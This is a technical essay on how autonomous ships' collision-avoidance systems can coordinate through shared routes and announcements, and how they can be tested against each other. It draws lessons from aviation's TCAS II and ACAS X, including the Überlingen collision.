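A forged route could make a ship plan for a turn that another ship never makes. VDES includes authentication to make such forgery harder, according to Crew Mirror's *IMO Greenlights SOLAS Updates to Boost Ship Tracking and Safety*. The Sea Traffic Management project protected its other services with a secure network but sent ship-to-ship routes over ordinary AIS. Even when a valid signature proves which ship sent a route, that ship may not follow it.

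Most departures from shared routes will probably be innocent. In the 2018 simulator experiment, a navigator who left the planned route had to enter a new one by hand before other ships could receive it. Aylward and colleagues thought it hardly conceivable that navigators would do this in typical traffic. They wanted the display to show more clearly when a ship was off its route. Half of their navigators rated the risk of relying too much on shared routes as high, and two more rated it extremely high.

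An autonomous ship can send each new plan automatically, so updates aren't forgotten. But a planner that revises its plan every minute would send a stream of announcements, and other ships' planners might react to each one. A standard could require a ship to complete any manoeuvre it announces unless safety requires a change, in which case the ship would have to cancel the manoeuvre explicitly.

Ships could also use honest announcements to gain an advantage. If one ship in the waiting game convincingly announces that it will wait, the other must either turn and lose 3 minutes or wait too and lose 100. The other ship will turn, and the announcing ship will lose nothing. An announcement should therefore never change which ship has to give way.

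### When crews agree by radio

Officers usually negotiate by voice over VHF radio, as Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) note in *A collaborative collision avoidance strategy for autonomous ships under mixed scenarios*. British maritime authorities have long warned against relying on this, after collisions in which crews had been using the radio to try to avoid each other. The wrong ship may answer a call, especially at night or in heavy traffic, and talking takes time that the ships could use to turn.

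Digital messages solve part of this problem. They can carry the sender's identity and position, which software can compare with a radar echo before it replies, and they avoid misunderstandings caused by accents or poor reception. But two ships can still agree on a plan while each misjudges the situation, or talk for too long. A protocol therefore needs a deadline after which both ships stop negotiating and follow the COLREGs. It would help to know how often voice agreements lead to rule-breaking. Aylward and colleagues recorded the radio traffic in their experiment but did not analyse it, so they could not tell whether the crews had agreed on the eleven breaches or had assumed too much from the routes.

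### When a message and a ship's movement disagree

IMO's guidelines treat AIS as a supplement to radar and a proper lookout, and the routes and announcements that ships send deserve no more trust than AIS data. Software can predict another ship's track twice, once from the ship's observed movement and once from its messages. If the predictions differ, the software may act more cautiously because of the message, but it should never act less cautiously because of it.

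Suppose another ship will pass 0.3 miles away on its present course, but has announced a turn that would widen the gap to 1.5 miles. The software should plan for 0.3 miles until it detects the turn. It should also plan for 0.3 miles if the present course gives 1.5 and the announced turn would reduce the gap to 0.3. The best response is a manoeuvre that is safe under both predictions. If none exists, the software should prioritise observed movement, because a forged or outdated message could otherwise steer the ship into real traffic.

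The software also needs a test for whether an announced turn has begun. A ship at 15 knots that has turned 20 degrees moves away from its old line at about 2.6 metres a second, so it will be 100 metres off that line after about 40 seconds, plus the time it takes to turn. If it is still on the old line well after that, other ships should discard the announcement and tell the sender.

The Rostock team set limits of this kind for its own vessels, planning to abort a run if a vessel strayed more than 10 metres from its track, 5 degrees from its heading or 1 metre a second from its planned speed. In the published run, the uncrewed boat was 11.4 metres off its track at one point, apparently near the start, but the run continued to the end. A standard for the open sea would need wider limits and software that always enforces them.

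A ship may not have time to check whether another ship will do what it announced. If one ship announces that it will turn 5 minutes before the closest point of approach, and the other needs 6 minutes to get clear, the second ship can't rely on the announcement because it has to act before it can see whether the first one turns.

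## Testing a collision-avoidance system against ships that react

Filters, ranked rules and shared messages reduce the risk of collision only if each maker's software uses them correctly, and testers must check this before the ships sail. They do most of this in simulation, because trials at sea are slow, expensive and too dangerous for the most important encounters. The tester gives the software control of one simulated ship, surrounds it with target ships and scores what happens. In most published tests, the target ships follow fixed tracks whatever the tested ship does, so the results provide little evidence of how the software would handle ships that respond.

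### DNV's 55 encounters

DNV offers a free set of standard encounters for such tests. Pedersen, Vasanthan and colleagues describe it in *Generating Structured Set of Encounters*. They designed it to improve on 22 situations that Imazu proposed in 1987. Imazu's situations fix every ship's position, course and speed. In those with several ships, all the ships would reach the same point at the same moment, which is unlikely at sea.

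The DNV set combines five basic encounters. The tested ship may meet another head-on, give way in a crossing, stand on in a crossing, overtake, or be overtaken. The set covers every combination of these encounters for one target ship (5 situations), two (15) and three (35). In six of the 15 two-target situations, the tested ship has a duty to keep clear of one target ship and to hold its course for the other. One of these is the case discussed earlier, in which one vessel is overtaking a ship while another crosses from its starboard side.

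The generator builds each encounter backwards from the point where the ships would meet. In the standard give-way crossing, the target starts 20 degrees off the tested ship's starboard bow, sails at 0.8 times the tested ship's speed and would hit it after 12 minutes. If the tested ship heads north at 15 knots, it covers 3 nautical miles in that time and the target covers 2.4. The target could then start 5 miles away and steer south-west, or start 0.65 miles away and head almost north, but in the second case the tested ship would be overtaking it. The generator therefore checks the type of every encounter, and tries again if the type is wrong or the target's track crosses land.

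Pedersen and colleagues intend the set for quick "pre-screening". A system that fails any of the 55 situations needs a software update before the next round, but passing them all is much weaker evidence that the system is reliable. Even if the situations were a random sample of real traffic, a system that fails 5% of the time would have about a 6% chance of passing all 55. Small changes in speed or position can also change what the software does, and DNV's free Ship Traffic Generator can produce any number of variants to test this.

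The set is also based on one interpretation of the rules. Its default tolerance for a head-on meeting is 5 degrees, so if a ship approaches on a nearly opposite course, 8 degrees off the port bow, the tested ship should stand on. Software with a 10-degree boundary would turn to starboard, and the tester would record a breach. The tester can change the tolerance, but two makers' results are comparable only if both testers use the same value.

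### The Dutch testbed and the Australian checklist

The Dutch maritime research institute MARIN has built a testbed for comparing collision-avoidance systems. According to MARIN's *Autonomy testbed for USVs* (2026), COMMIT, the Dutch military's procurement and IT organisation, and Singapore's Defence Science and Technology Agency commissioned it as a step towards certification. Over a year and a half, the partners chose scenarios using the judgement of experienced seafarers and AIS records from two sea areas. They then scored two collision-avoidance systems on safety, compliance with the COLREGs and operational performance, which includes how efficiently a vessel reaches its waypoints.

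MARIN has not published the two systems' names or scores. In the example it shows, a USV heading north meets three vessels on collision courses, once under each system. This comparison can show which system handles the same traffic better, but it never puts the two systems in the same encounter.

The British-based company Robosys also took its navigation software, VOYAGER AI, to MARIN. MarineLink's *Robosys Validates VOYAGER AI Maritime Autonomy Software* (2026) reports that the software was tested on the 55 DNV encounters, dense traffic based on AIS records, fishing vessels, waters near the shore and random encounters. "Validates" seems too strong, because the article gives no scores and MARIN still describes the testbed as an initial concept.

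An Australian proposal defines a pass more explicitly. *The AMC Test for Maritime Autonomous Navigation Systems* (Bonser, 2024) describes 80 simulated scenarios from the Australian Maritime College: 32 in the open sea, 8 in restricted visibility, 20 near the coast and 20 with more complex navigation. The software runs each scenario once with each of three ships, for 240 runs in total. A 250-metre ship must pass at least 2 nautical miles from other vessels, a 150-metre ship 1.5 and a 50-metre ship 1. These distances come from industry feedback.

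The sample sheet, which is for a crossing, requires action 12 minutes ahead for all three ships. The assessor also records whether the manoeuvre was bold and obvious, whether the ship turned rather than slowed, and whether there was "any ambiguity" about its actions. The last question matters for coordination, but an assessor watching from outside has to guess the answer. If another maker's software controlled the target ship, the assessor could check whether that software misinterpreted the manoeuvre.

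### How a rule becomes a score

Testers can measure how close a ship came to breaking a rule by writing the rule in temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must hold throughout a run or at some point during it. Each rule then gives a margin that is positive if the ship complied and negative if it did not, rather than only a pass or fail.

Suppose a give-way ship must always stay at least D nautical miles from the other ship, and must turn by at least Ψ degrees within the first T minutes. If d(t) is the distance between the ships at time t and ψ(t) is how far the ship has turned, the margin is

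margin = min{ min over all t of (d(t) − D)/D, max over t ≤ T of (ψ(t) − Ψ)/Ψ }.

To calculate the margin, the tester replaces "always" with the lowest value during the run, "at some point" with the highest, and "and" with the lower of the two results, then limits the margin to between −1 and 1. If D is 1 mile and Ψ is 20 degrees, a ship that passes at 1.2 miles scores 0.2 for distance. If it has turned only 15 degrees by the deadline, it scores −0.25 for the turn, so its margin for the run is −0.25. A 30-degree turn would have scored 0.5, making the margin 0.2. Because the lower score sets the margin, a ship cannot make up for a late or small turn by passing farther away.

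Pedersen, Vasanthan and colleagues (2025), in *Formalizing Testing of Collision Avoidance Systems using Signal Temporal Logic*, wrote formulas of this kind for eight of the COLREGs. Under their version of Rule 17, the stand-on vessel must hold its course and speed until the time to the closest point of approach falls to 7 minutes. It may then manoeuvre, must manoeuvre at 5 minutes, and must never let that time fall to 2 minutes. The paper presents these values as examples that testers can adjust.

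By these numbers, ship B in the first worked example breaks Rule 17 because it halves its speed at 12 minutes, and ship A would fail the Australian checklist because it gives way at 6 minutes. If both makers had tuned their software to these published numbers, A would have turned by 12 minutes, B would have waited until 7, and they would have avoided the conflict. The thresholds in a widely used test could improve coordination even before anyone runs the test, as long as testers agree on them.

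### A good score for a strange manoeuvre

The 2025 paper also shows how a scoring formula can miss something that matters to other ships. In its example, the tested ship meets one ship head-on while another crosses from its port side, so it must turn for the first and stand on for the second. Both target ships sail in straight lines. The team scored two ways of handling this:

| Rule and target ship | Turn to starboard | Full circle, then turn to starboard |
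|---|---|---|
| Rule 14, head-on ship | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Rule 8, head-on ship | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Rule 2, crossing ship | −0.02 | 1.00 |
| Rule 8, crossing ship | −0.13 | 0.01 |
| Rule 17, crossing ship | −1.00 | 1.00 |

The full circle satisfies every rule and earns a perfect score for standing on, possibly because it began after the 7-minute limit, when the formula permits a manoeuvre. But few officers would expect a stand-on vessel to sail in a circle, and a crossing ship that was about to give way might well have turned into its path. The target ships sailed in straight lines, so the circle could not cause this problem and lower the score.

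Vasanthan, van de Merwe and colleagues (2025), in *The Challenges of Building Trust in Autonomous Navigation Systems*, argue that human testers should still examine individual runs, even when software generates and scores thousands of them. An experienced navigator would notice the circle, for example, but a formula might not detect it.

### Choosing the next encounter

The margin also helps testers decide what to simulate next, because a low positive value suggests that similar encounters may fail. *Automatic simulation-based testing of autonomous ships using Gaussian processes and temporal logic* (Torben et al., 2022) uses a statistical model called a Gaussian process to guide this choice. The model uses the results of simulated encounters to estimate the margin in untested ones and the uncertainty of each estimate. Estimates are more certain for encounters similar to those already simulated.

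A simple way to use the model is to subtract twice the uncertainty from the estimated margin and run the encounter with the lowest result. Suppose three crossings remain, which differ only in the target's bearing:

| Target's bearing | Estimated margin | Uncertainty | Cautious estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20° | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| 40° | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 60° | 0.50 | 0.30 | −0.10 |

The crossing at 60 degrees has the best estimated margin, but the tester should still run it because that estimate is so uncertain. If the run gives a margin of 0.45, all three cautious estimates will be positive and the tester can stop. If it gives −0.2, the tester has found a failure.

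Torben and colleagues tested their method on the collision-avoidance system of a small, fast vessel. The method covered the chosen range of encounters in a feasible time and found failures that would have been hard to detect by hand or by testing every possible encounter. *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* uses a similar search for low margins to generate difficult traffic for training.

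The model relies on similar encounters having similar margins. This is reasonable when the target ships hold their course, but less reasonable when they react, as they did in the Swedish simulations. A tester using reactive target ships would therefore need to run more encounters, with smaller differences between them, before trusting an estimate for the encounters in between.

### What fixed tracks leave out

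DNV's approach doesn't require target ships to follow fixed tracks. The test set-up that accompanies the 55 encounters allows them to run the same collision-avoidance system as the tested ship, a different one, or one that breaks the rules. *Leveraging Collision Avoidance Robustness to Establish Situational Awareness Requirements* (Løvoll, Karolius and colleagues, 2025) describes a DNV simulator in which every ship can have its own system, but in the paper's head-on test the target still sails in a straight line.

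Simple target ships are useful because every system then faces the same traffic, the tester can repeat a run after an update, and it is clear which system caused a collision. A fixed track is also realistic when the tested ship must give way, because the other vessel is supposed to hold its course.

However, that covers only two of the five basic encounters. In a head-on meeting, both ships should turn. In the other two, the tested ship is the stand-on vessel, either in a crossing or while being overtaken, and should normally hold course while the other ship manoeuvres. A target on a fixed track never gives way, so it can test only how the stand-on ship handles an emergency. This omission is serious because the overtaken ships in the Swedish simulations failed to hold course.

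Fixed tracks also hide the trouble that a tested ship makes for others. Løvoll and colleagues studied how errors in a target's measured position affect collision avoidance, simulating each level of error 1,000 times. In a crossing, the average passing distance fell only from 358 metres with perfect data to about 330 metres with typical errors of 8 metres or more. But even with perfect data, the tested ship changed course by more than 10 degrees about seven times in a single crossing, and it did so more often with larger errors. Løvoll and colleagues suspect that these frequent course changes come from a weakness in the simplified program they used.

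Another ship's software would have had to interpret each of those turns. If it assumed after each turn that the ship would hold its new heading, as AIM and the Genoa planner do, it could have recalculated its own route seven times. Løvoll and colleagues sensibly count course changes as well as distance, but testing what those changes lead to requires a target ship that reacts.

### Target ships that behave like human crews

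*Incorporating Probabilistic Mutual Interactions in Simulation-Based Safety Evaluation* (Ishii and Tamaru, June 2026) presents a target ship that reacts as ships off eastern Japan do. Ishii and Tamaru used a week of AIS data for ships at least 80 metres long, leaving out Tokyo Bay, where traffic services influence how ships move. This gave them 821,972 samples of ships meeting on courses within 30 degrees of opposite.

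Their model starts from the point where one ship would hit the other if it steered straight for that point at its present speed. Let Y be how far this point lies to starboard of the ship's heading line, in nautical miles, with negative values to port. When the ships' lengths, speeds and other inputs have their average values, the published coefficients reduce to

p = 1 / (1 + e^(0.64 − 5.27Y)),

where p is the probability that the ships pass starboard to starboard. If the point is dead ahead, p is 34%. If it is 0.2 miles to port, p is 15%, and if it is 0.2 miles to starboard, p is 60%.

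The model's prediction is most uncertain, with p at 50%, when the ships would pass starboard to starboard at about 0.12 nautical miles, or 220 metres. An officer there can turn to starboard, as Rule 14 requires, and cross the other ship's path. A turn to port would widen the gap with less effort, but it could be disastrous if the other ship turns to starboard.

This simple model predicted the passing side correctly in 90.6% of the samples. A small neural network was only slightly more accurate, at 91.0%, so Ishii and Tamaru kept the simple model, which is easier to interpret. Always predicting port to port would have been right in 64% of the samples, which makes the 90.6% less impressive. Some samples also come from ships that had already finished manoeuvring. And because Ishii and Tamaru split the samples randomly between training and testing, both sets probably contain moments from the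 same meetings.

The simulator steers a target ship by drawing a passing side at random using these probabilities, then a distance from a range typical of real ships, and finding the manoeuvre that comes closest to producing that distance. When the point of collision is dead ahead, the median distance is about a third of a mile. The Australian checklist requires 1.5 miles for a 150-metre ship, so software that passes it would regularly meet crews who accept much less room.

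Ishii and Tamaru then ran a basic avoidance program against this target 100,000 times from the same starting positions, 5 miles apart and close to the most uncertain geometry. In some runs one ship turned to starboard and the other to port, so they stayed on a collision course. This failure cannot happen with a target on a fixed track. Ishii and Tamaru do not say how many runs were dangerous, so the experiment does not show how often such conflicts happen.

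So far the model covers only head-on and nearly head-on encounters between two ships, though Ishii and Tamaru plan to extend it to others. Its larger limitation is that it reproduces today's human traffic. Another maker's software might always turn to starboard, wait to act until the ships are 40 lengths apart, or revise its route every minute. A model fitted to human crews would rarely behave in these ways, however much data it had.

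### The cost of testing everyone against everyone

The direct solution is cross-play, which means testing different makers' software against each other. If 20 makers take part and each system is tested against all 20 as targets, including a copy of itself, there are 20 × 20 = 400 pairings. Running every pairing through the 55 DNV encounters takes 22,000 runs.

This is practical if the software runs quickly. If each run covers 30 minutes of sailing and the simulation is 100 times faster than real time, one computer would finish in less than five days. But testing software that can run only in real time, perhaps because it depends on the maker's own hardware, would take 458 days on one test rig.

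The figure of 22,000 also assumes that all the target ships in a run have the same software. Fifty of the 55 encounters have two or three target ships, and failures among several ships may depend on the mixture. Twenty systems can form 22 × 21 × 20 / 6 = 1,540 different three-ship line-ups, if a system may appear more than once. That is before counting scenarios or deciding which ship has which role. Trying every system in every position in all 55 encounters would take

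5 × 20² + 15 × 20³ + 35 × 20⁴ = 5,722,000 runs.

Repeating each encounter with different sensor errors multiplies the total again. With 1,000 repetitions, as in the DNV simulations, even the basic table would need 22 million runs.

When a maker updates its system, testers must repeat 39 of the 400 pairings, or 2,145 runs, and 210 of the 1,540 three-ship line-ups. If all 20 makers released two versions a year, the pairings alone would take 85,800 runs a year, nearly four times as many as the original table. Computers could do the runs, but people would have to investigate the failures. If only 1% of the runs went wrong, they would have 858 cases a year to explain.

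### A reference set of opponents

A test with fewer runs would use a small panel of target ships to represent the rest of the traffic. One might give way early and another late. A third could use its Rule 17 permission as soon as the test allows, a fourth could imitate human crews, and a fifth could ignore its duties. Testing a new version against all five in the 55 encounters would take 275 runs instead of 2,145, and that number would not grow as more makers entered the market.

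The panel has to cover the ways real products differ. A panel of ships that all turn at 12 minutes would miss the conflict between A and B, whatever other differences it included. Testers could run the full table once every few years and choose the opponents that best predict which products have trouble with each other. They could also simulate mixed traffic, because five opponents form only 15 different pairs for encounters with two target ships.

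Tests against reference opponents can't reveal a problem that arises only between two particular systems. If two makers have ships on the same route, as the developers of Genbu and Mikage do, testing their systems together would be worth the extra runs.

### Searching for the worst case

A tester can train an opponent to cause failures instead of choosing opponents in advance. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues, 2026) trained a policy to steer two target ships towards a collision with the tested ship. The policy could give each target ship up to five new waypoints, and its reward discouraged abrupt changes of direction so that the tracks would look plausible. The tested software was deliberately simple and could respond to only one ship at a time, by reducing to half throttle and turning a fixed angle to starboard.

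The policy caused a collision in 68 of 100 traffic situations made with DNV's generator. In some of the others, the target ships were too slow or too far away to reach the tested ship. When Sitorus and colleagues made the tested software turn to port instead, the same policy caused only 19 collisions. After more training with both versions of the software, it caused 55, so most of the apparent improvement in safety came from the policy's lack of practice against the new version.

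Testers should therefore not rank products by how well they survive an opponent trained against just one of them. Training a new opponent for every product and update would be fairer but slow, because each training run generally took more than five days on 64 processor cores.

The reward also had no term for the traffic rules. Some of the collisions may have involved target ships that no software could have avoided, so they don't necessarily point to a defect. To test how the system handles other makers' ships, it would be more useful to limit the search to lawful behaviour and vary when the target ship acts, how far it turns and whether it slows down. With so few variables, the statistical model described earlier could do much of the searching, and a real competitor's ship could cause any failure found.

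### Sharing software without revealing it

Cross-play requires makers to hand over software that they would rather keep secret. Sitorus and colleagues' simulator lets them do this without revealing the code. It runs each part of a ship as a compiled file that accepts inputs and returns outputs at set times. To test another collision-avoidance system, the tester replaces one file.

The arrangement needs a host that competing makers trust. A classification society could do this, and DNV has some of the relevant experience. *Towards simulation-based verification of autonomous navigation systems* describes a prototype that connected manufacturers' navigation software to a simulator. DNV's *Proving the case for simulation-based testing* reports that the company ran a project on autonomous ships in its Simulation Trust Center.

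A rival can observe how a sealed module behaves, even without seeing how its software works. With unlimited access, the rival could train a policy against the module and learn, for instance, that it always turns early if the other ship waits. The rival's ships could then play the waiting game with much better information. But makers also need to practise with each other's ships, so a sensible compromise would let them train against each other's modules on the host's computers, without access to the full tracks and with a reward that penalises any breach of duty.

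The host must also make sure that the module matches the software on the ships. The version numbers that class rules already require would help with this. If a system learns on board, its sealed copy would be out of date soon after the maker submitted it.

When two modules fail together, the host can calculate the temporal-logic margins for both ships to decide which maker should change its software. If one ship broke a rule, its maker should fix the software. If both ships have positive margins and still come dangerously close, the standard is at fault, and the host should publish the case so that every maker can deal with it.

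### The risk of training to a public test

Anyone can download the details of DNV's 55 encounters. This helps small companies and researchers, but it also lets a maker adjust its software until it passes those specific cases. A maker could also overfit a learned policy to them unintentionally by including the encounters in its training. No published study appears to have measured how much tuning or training on these encounters improves a system's results.

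Testers can use DNV's generator to create new encounters of the published types with different speeds, bearings and times. If a system passes all 55 published encounters but only 85% of a few hundred new ones, its maker has probably tuned it to the test, whether deliberately or not.

The host should also vary each reference opponent's timing between runs and keep some opponents secret. If the late-acting opponent always turned at exactly 6 minutes, a policy could learn to wait for that turn, and testing from new starting positions would not reveal this.

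The thresholds should stay public, because makers can agree on when to give way only if they know what the test requires. Only the encounters and opponents need to be secret. A maker learns something about them from every result, so the host should limit the number of attempts and generate new encounters for each one.

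## How aviation made different collision-avoidance systems compatible

Aviation has already faced a version of the ships' problem. Since March 2025, large airliners in Europe may carry either of two collision-avoidance systems with quite different software. Before regulators allowed the newer one, its developers had to show that it worked safely alongside the older one.

The older system is TCAS II, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System. It is a last resort for when air traffic control has failed to keep two aircraft apart. At least 25,000 aircraft carry it, according to the *ACAS Guide* (2025) from EUROCONTROL, Europe's air traffic organisation. Four companies sell the equipment, but they all use the same collision-avoidance logic.

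### How two airliners choose opposite directions

A TCAS II unit sends radio queries to the transponders of nearby aircraft, which reply with their altitude. The unit divides the distance to each aircraft by the closing speed to estimate the time to the closest point of approach. According to the FAA, the American aviation regulator, it then alerts the pilots in two stages. A traffic advisory tells them to look for the other aircraft. A resolution advisory tells them to climb, descend or limit their vertical speed, but never to turn.

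Before choosing a direction, the unit checks for a message from the other aircraft. If there is none, it calculates whether climbing or descending would give more room. It then transmits its choice once a second as a restriction on the other unit, so a unit that has chosen to climb restricts the other to descending. Occasionally both units choose the same direction at the same moment, and the one with the higher transponder address, a unique identifying number, reverses its choice.

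Suppose two airliners meet head-on at 35,000 feet, each flying at 450 knots, with A 100 feet higher than B. With the FAA's alert times for that altitude and its standard pilot response, the encounter goes roughly like this:

| Seconds before passing | Distance apart (nautical miles) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | 12 | Both units issue a traffic advisory |
| 35 | 8.75 | A's unit chooses to climb and transmits the restriction |
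| 34 | 8.5 | B's unit, which has received it, chooses to descend |
| 30 | 7.5 | A's pilot starts to climb |
| 29 | 7.25 | B's pilot starts to descend |
| 18 | 4.5 | The vertical gap reaches 600 feet, the target at this altitude, and both units call for level flight |
| 0 | 0 | The aircraft pass about 800 feet apart vertically |

If B's pilot did nothing, A's climb would still open a 600-foot gap with about 8 seconds to spare. But if B's pilot climbed too, the gap would stay at little more than 100 feet, however well A's pilot followed the advice.

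### The collision over Überlingen

On 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 and a Tupolev 154 collided near Überlingen in southern Germany while both were descending. The German accident investigation bureau, BFU, recorded 71 deaths in its *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

Both aircraft had been flying at 36,000 feet. Their TCAS units coordinated correctly, issuing an advisory to descend to the Boeing and an advisory to climb to the Tupolev. The controller, who did not know about these advisories, told the Tupolev to descend. One Tupolev crew member pointed out that the advisory was to climb, and another said that the controller was guiding them down. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller, while the Boeing's crew followed TCAS. Eight seconds before the aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, the Tupolev's advisory was to climb faster.

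Seventeen months earlier, a Boeing 747 crew over Japan had followed a controller's instruction to descend despite a TCAS advisory to climb, and nearly hit a DC-10 that was also descending. The last-second manoeuvres injured 100 of the 677 people on board the two aircraft.

EUROCONTROL warns that a pilot who ignores a TCAS advisory may leave the other aircraft less well protected than if the pilot's own aircraft had no TCAS, because the other aircraft's unit is still restricted to choices that fit what the two units agreed.

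### Clearer rules and a way to reverse

FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that the investigators found the international rules on responding to advisories ambiguous, and that national regulators and equipment makers had interpreted them differently. Ship makers face a similar ambiguity in the word "early" in the COLREGs.

The rules now state explicitly that pilots must follow the advisory even if it contradicts the controller's instructions, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft, and must never manoeuvre against it. Once a pilot reports an advisory, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path. EUROCONTROL acknowledges that some pilots still don't comply.

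The software on both aircraft, version 7.0, also had a weakness. It could reverse its advice during an encounter, but not if the aircraft stayed within 100 feet of each other's altitude as they climbed or descended together. Observations in Europe revealed the weakness and led to a proposed correction in 2004, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2018), an American research centre that helped to test the correction. The laboratory's *Evaluation of TCAS II Version 7.1 using the FAA Fast-Time Encounter Generator* describes more than eight million simulated encounters based on real American flights, including some in which one pilot ignored the advice.

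The corrected version, 7.1, detects when two aircraft are still converging despite an advisory. It reverses the advice to the pilot who is complying and changes the other pilot's advice to match what that aircraft is already doing. In a case like Überlingen, the Boeing would get an order to climb and the Tupolev an order to keep descending. The reversal must come at least 10 seconds after the first advisory, so that pilots have time to respond, and at least 4 seconds before the closest approach. The reversal works even if the other aircraft has an older version.

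TCAS also allows only one reversal of this kind per encounter between two equipped aircraft. A similar limit could stop ships from endlessly revising their plans in response to each other, as they sometimes did in the Swedish and Genoa simulations. But ship encounters last much longer, so a ship might have good reason to change its plan twice.

### A new system that had to fit in

Engineers wrote the logic of TCAS II by hand, as rules and thresholds. For its successor, ACAS X, they assigned probabilities to the ways aircraft and pilots might behave, and penalties to near-collisions, alerts and changes of advice. A computer calculated the advice with the lowest expected penalty for each situation and stored the results in tables. If the penalty were 1,000 for a near-collision and 10 for an alert, for example, an alert would be worthwhile only if it reduced the chance of a near-collision by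 more than one percentage point.

The costs work much like the reward in reinforcement learning. ACAS X is therefore a closer precedent for learned ship policies than TCAS II, although all its optimisation happens before installation.

ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, coordinates with TCAS II. The European Union (2025) now requires turbine-powered aeroplanes that weigh more than 5,700 kilograms or may carry more than 19 passengers to have either ACAS Xa or TCAS II version 7.1. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, notes that no other variant of ACAS X has been shown to be equivalent to version 7.1 in European airspace.

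Two standards bodies, RTCA in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, jointly wrote a standard for making collision-avoidance systems compatible. The American edition is *Minimum Aviation System Performance Standards (MASPS) for the Interoperability of Airborne Collision* (2020), or DO-382, and the European edition is *ED-264*. Its main aim is to keep new systems from degrading the operation of existing ones. The standard covers several combinations of radio equipment, and anyone who writes an equipment standard for a future system should use it as guidance. It does not specify how well a system must avoid collisions, and meeting it does not guarantee approval.

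In the equipment standard for ACAS X, RTCA requires makers to meet the compatibility provisions "without exception or deviation". Makers may depart from many of the other technical requirements if they show that their alternative performs equally well and does not affect compatibility. Shipping could copy this division, with a strict standard for what other ships rely on and more freedom for the rest.

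### Simulating old and new together

RTCA published DO-382 two years after the first ACAS X equipment standard, so it mainly serves later systems. EUROCONTROL's *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022) describes the European tests of ACAS Xa. The tests used criteria from 2015, which treat performance in mixed traffic as at least as important as performance when every aircraft has the new system.

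The team started with more than 12 million flight hours of radar data from nine countries. Where the records showed that an aircraft had received a resolution advisory, the team removed the advisory's effect from the track. Otherwise, the simulated aircraft would have been avoiding each other before the system under test did anything. Ship testers who use AIS tracks have the same problem, but it is harder to solve because AIS doesn't record why a ship turned.

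The team used these data to build a statistical model and generated 9 million dangerous encounters, in which the aircraft would pass within 500 feet of each other horizontally. It simulated them with TCAS II on both aircraft, with ACAS Xa on both, and with TCAS II on one and ACAS Xa on the other. Some runs included a pilot who ignored the advice. The team ran about 140 million combinations of encounters and system behaviour, which took three months on cloud computers.

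The main measure was the risk ratio, the number of near-collisions with a system divided by the number without one. A near-collision means passing within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time. Before mixed pairs, these are the results for each system on its own:

| | TCAS II | ACAS Xa |
|---|---|---|
| Risk ratio, all encounters, pilots comply | 4.9% | 3.7–4.2% |
| Risk ratio, both aircraft equipped, one pilot ignores the advice | 3.9% | 2.1% |
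| Risk ratio, both equipped, 5,000–13,500 feet, pilots comply | 0.36% | 0.40–0.46% |
| Resolution advisories in the recorded encounters | 1,624 | 638 |

When both aircraft had a system and both pilots complied, the overall risk ratio was below 0.2% with either system. When one pilot ignored the advice, the ratio rose to 3.9% with TCAS II, roughly twenty times as high. Whether both pilots complied therefore mattered much more than which system their aircraft carried.

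Mixed pairs also did well, with a risk ratio below 0.25%. Overall, they did not differ significantly from pairs of TCAS II aircraft as long as the other aircraft broadcast its position over ADS-B, aviation's counterpart to AIS. Between 5,000 and 13,500 feet, however, mixed pairs had significantly more near-collisions than TCAS II pairs. EUROCONTROL traced the problem to encounters where both aircraft were climbing or both descending, and ACAS Xa instructed its pilot to level off after passing through the other's altitude. Between two equipped aircraft, this happened only when the ACAS Xa aircraft had priority in the coordination, so testing both roles matters here too.

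The simulations also suggested that mixed traffic can be worse than traffic with either system alone. In encounters between equipped aircraft, ACAS Xa alone issued 40% fewer advisories to cross the other aircraft's altitude than TCAS II alone. But EUROCONTROL expects more of these advisories during the changeover than there are now. The increase could affect safety because some pilots are reluctant to follow them. Testing each system only against copies of itself would not have revealed this increase.

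EUROCONTROL still recommended accepting ACAS Xa. It calculated that if more than one pilot in 18 ignored the system's advice, ACAS Xa's better performance in those cases would outweigh the extra risk at those altitudes. Studies of real flights suggest that the share is higher. The recommendation seems reasonable, and it was easier to make because Europe had published its criteria years earlier. These allow a marginal loss of safety at some altitudes in return for a substantial overall gain. A standard for ships would need a similar rule to decide, for example, whether fewer collisions between crossing ships justify slightly more during overtaking.

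### What ships could copy

The most useful feature of TCAS to copy is that the aircraft have to agree on very little. A message gives the other unit a direction to choose, but no route or explanation. Units repeat the message every second, so losing one does little harm. Unlike ships in a negotiation, neither unit has to wait for the other to accept.

In a crossing, ships could send an equivalent message about which one will pass ahead. When ship B slowed down in the first worked example, it could have sent ship A a message to pass ahead. A would still have had to keep clear, but its software would have ruled out the turn behind B that brought the ships within 260 metres of each other. The makers would not have had to agree on when to act.

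Ships could also break ties using the identity number they already broadcast over AIS. This would help when one ship's system classifies an encounter as crossing and the other's as overtaking, and each plans for the other to give way. But a permanent tie-break would always favour the same ships, and the others would regularly lose time and fuel by giving way, whereas an airliner loses little by descending a few hundred feet. Alternating daily between favouring the higher and the lower number would be fairer.

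Shipping could also adopt the duty to prove compatibility, which would require a maker to show that its new system does not make encounters more dangerous for ships already in service. This requires no new equipment on board. It would cost more than in aviation, because the twenty ship makers in the earlier example form 400 pairings, while aviation's two kinds of logic form only four.

### Where the comparison breaks down

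TCAS cannot detect an aircraft without a working transponder. In 2006 two aircraft with TCAS collided over Brazil because one crew didn't know that their transponder had stopped working, and 154 people died. This failure is rare among airliners, but many small boats don't carry the equivalent equipment at all. A ship could coordinate with other vessels when possible, but it would have to be able to avoid them without coordination.

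Ships also have more complicated choices. They can turn either way, by any amount, or change speed, but land or shallow water may rule out some of these options. TCAS avoids the comparable problem by issuing no resolution advisories below about 1,000 feet above the ground. Switching off coordination near land would not work for ships, because much of the dense traffic is there. Encounters with several ships are also common there, whereas fewer than 1% of resolution advisories involve two other aircraft at once. EUROCONTROL had too few recorded cases of such encounters between three aircraft to model them reliably, and relied on American simulations.

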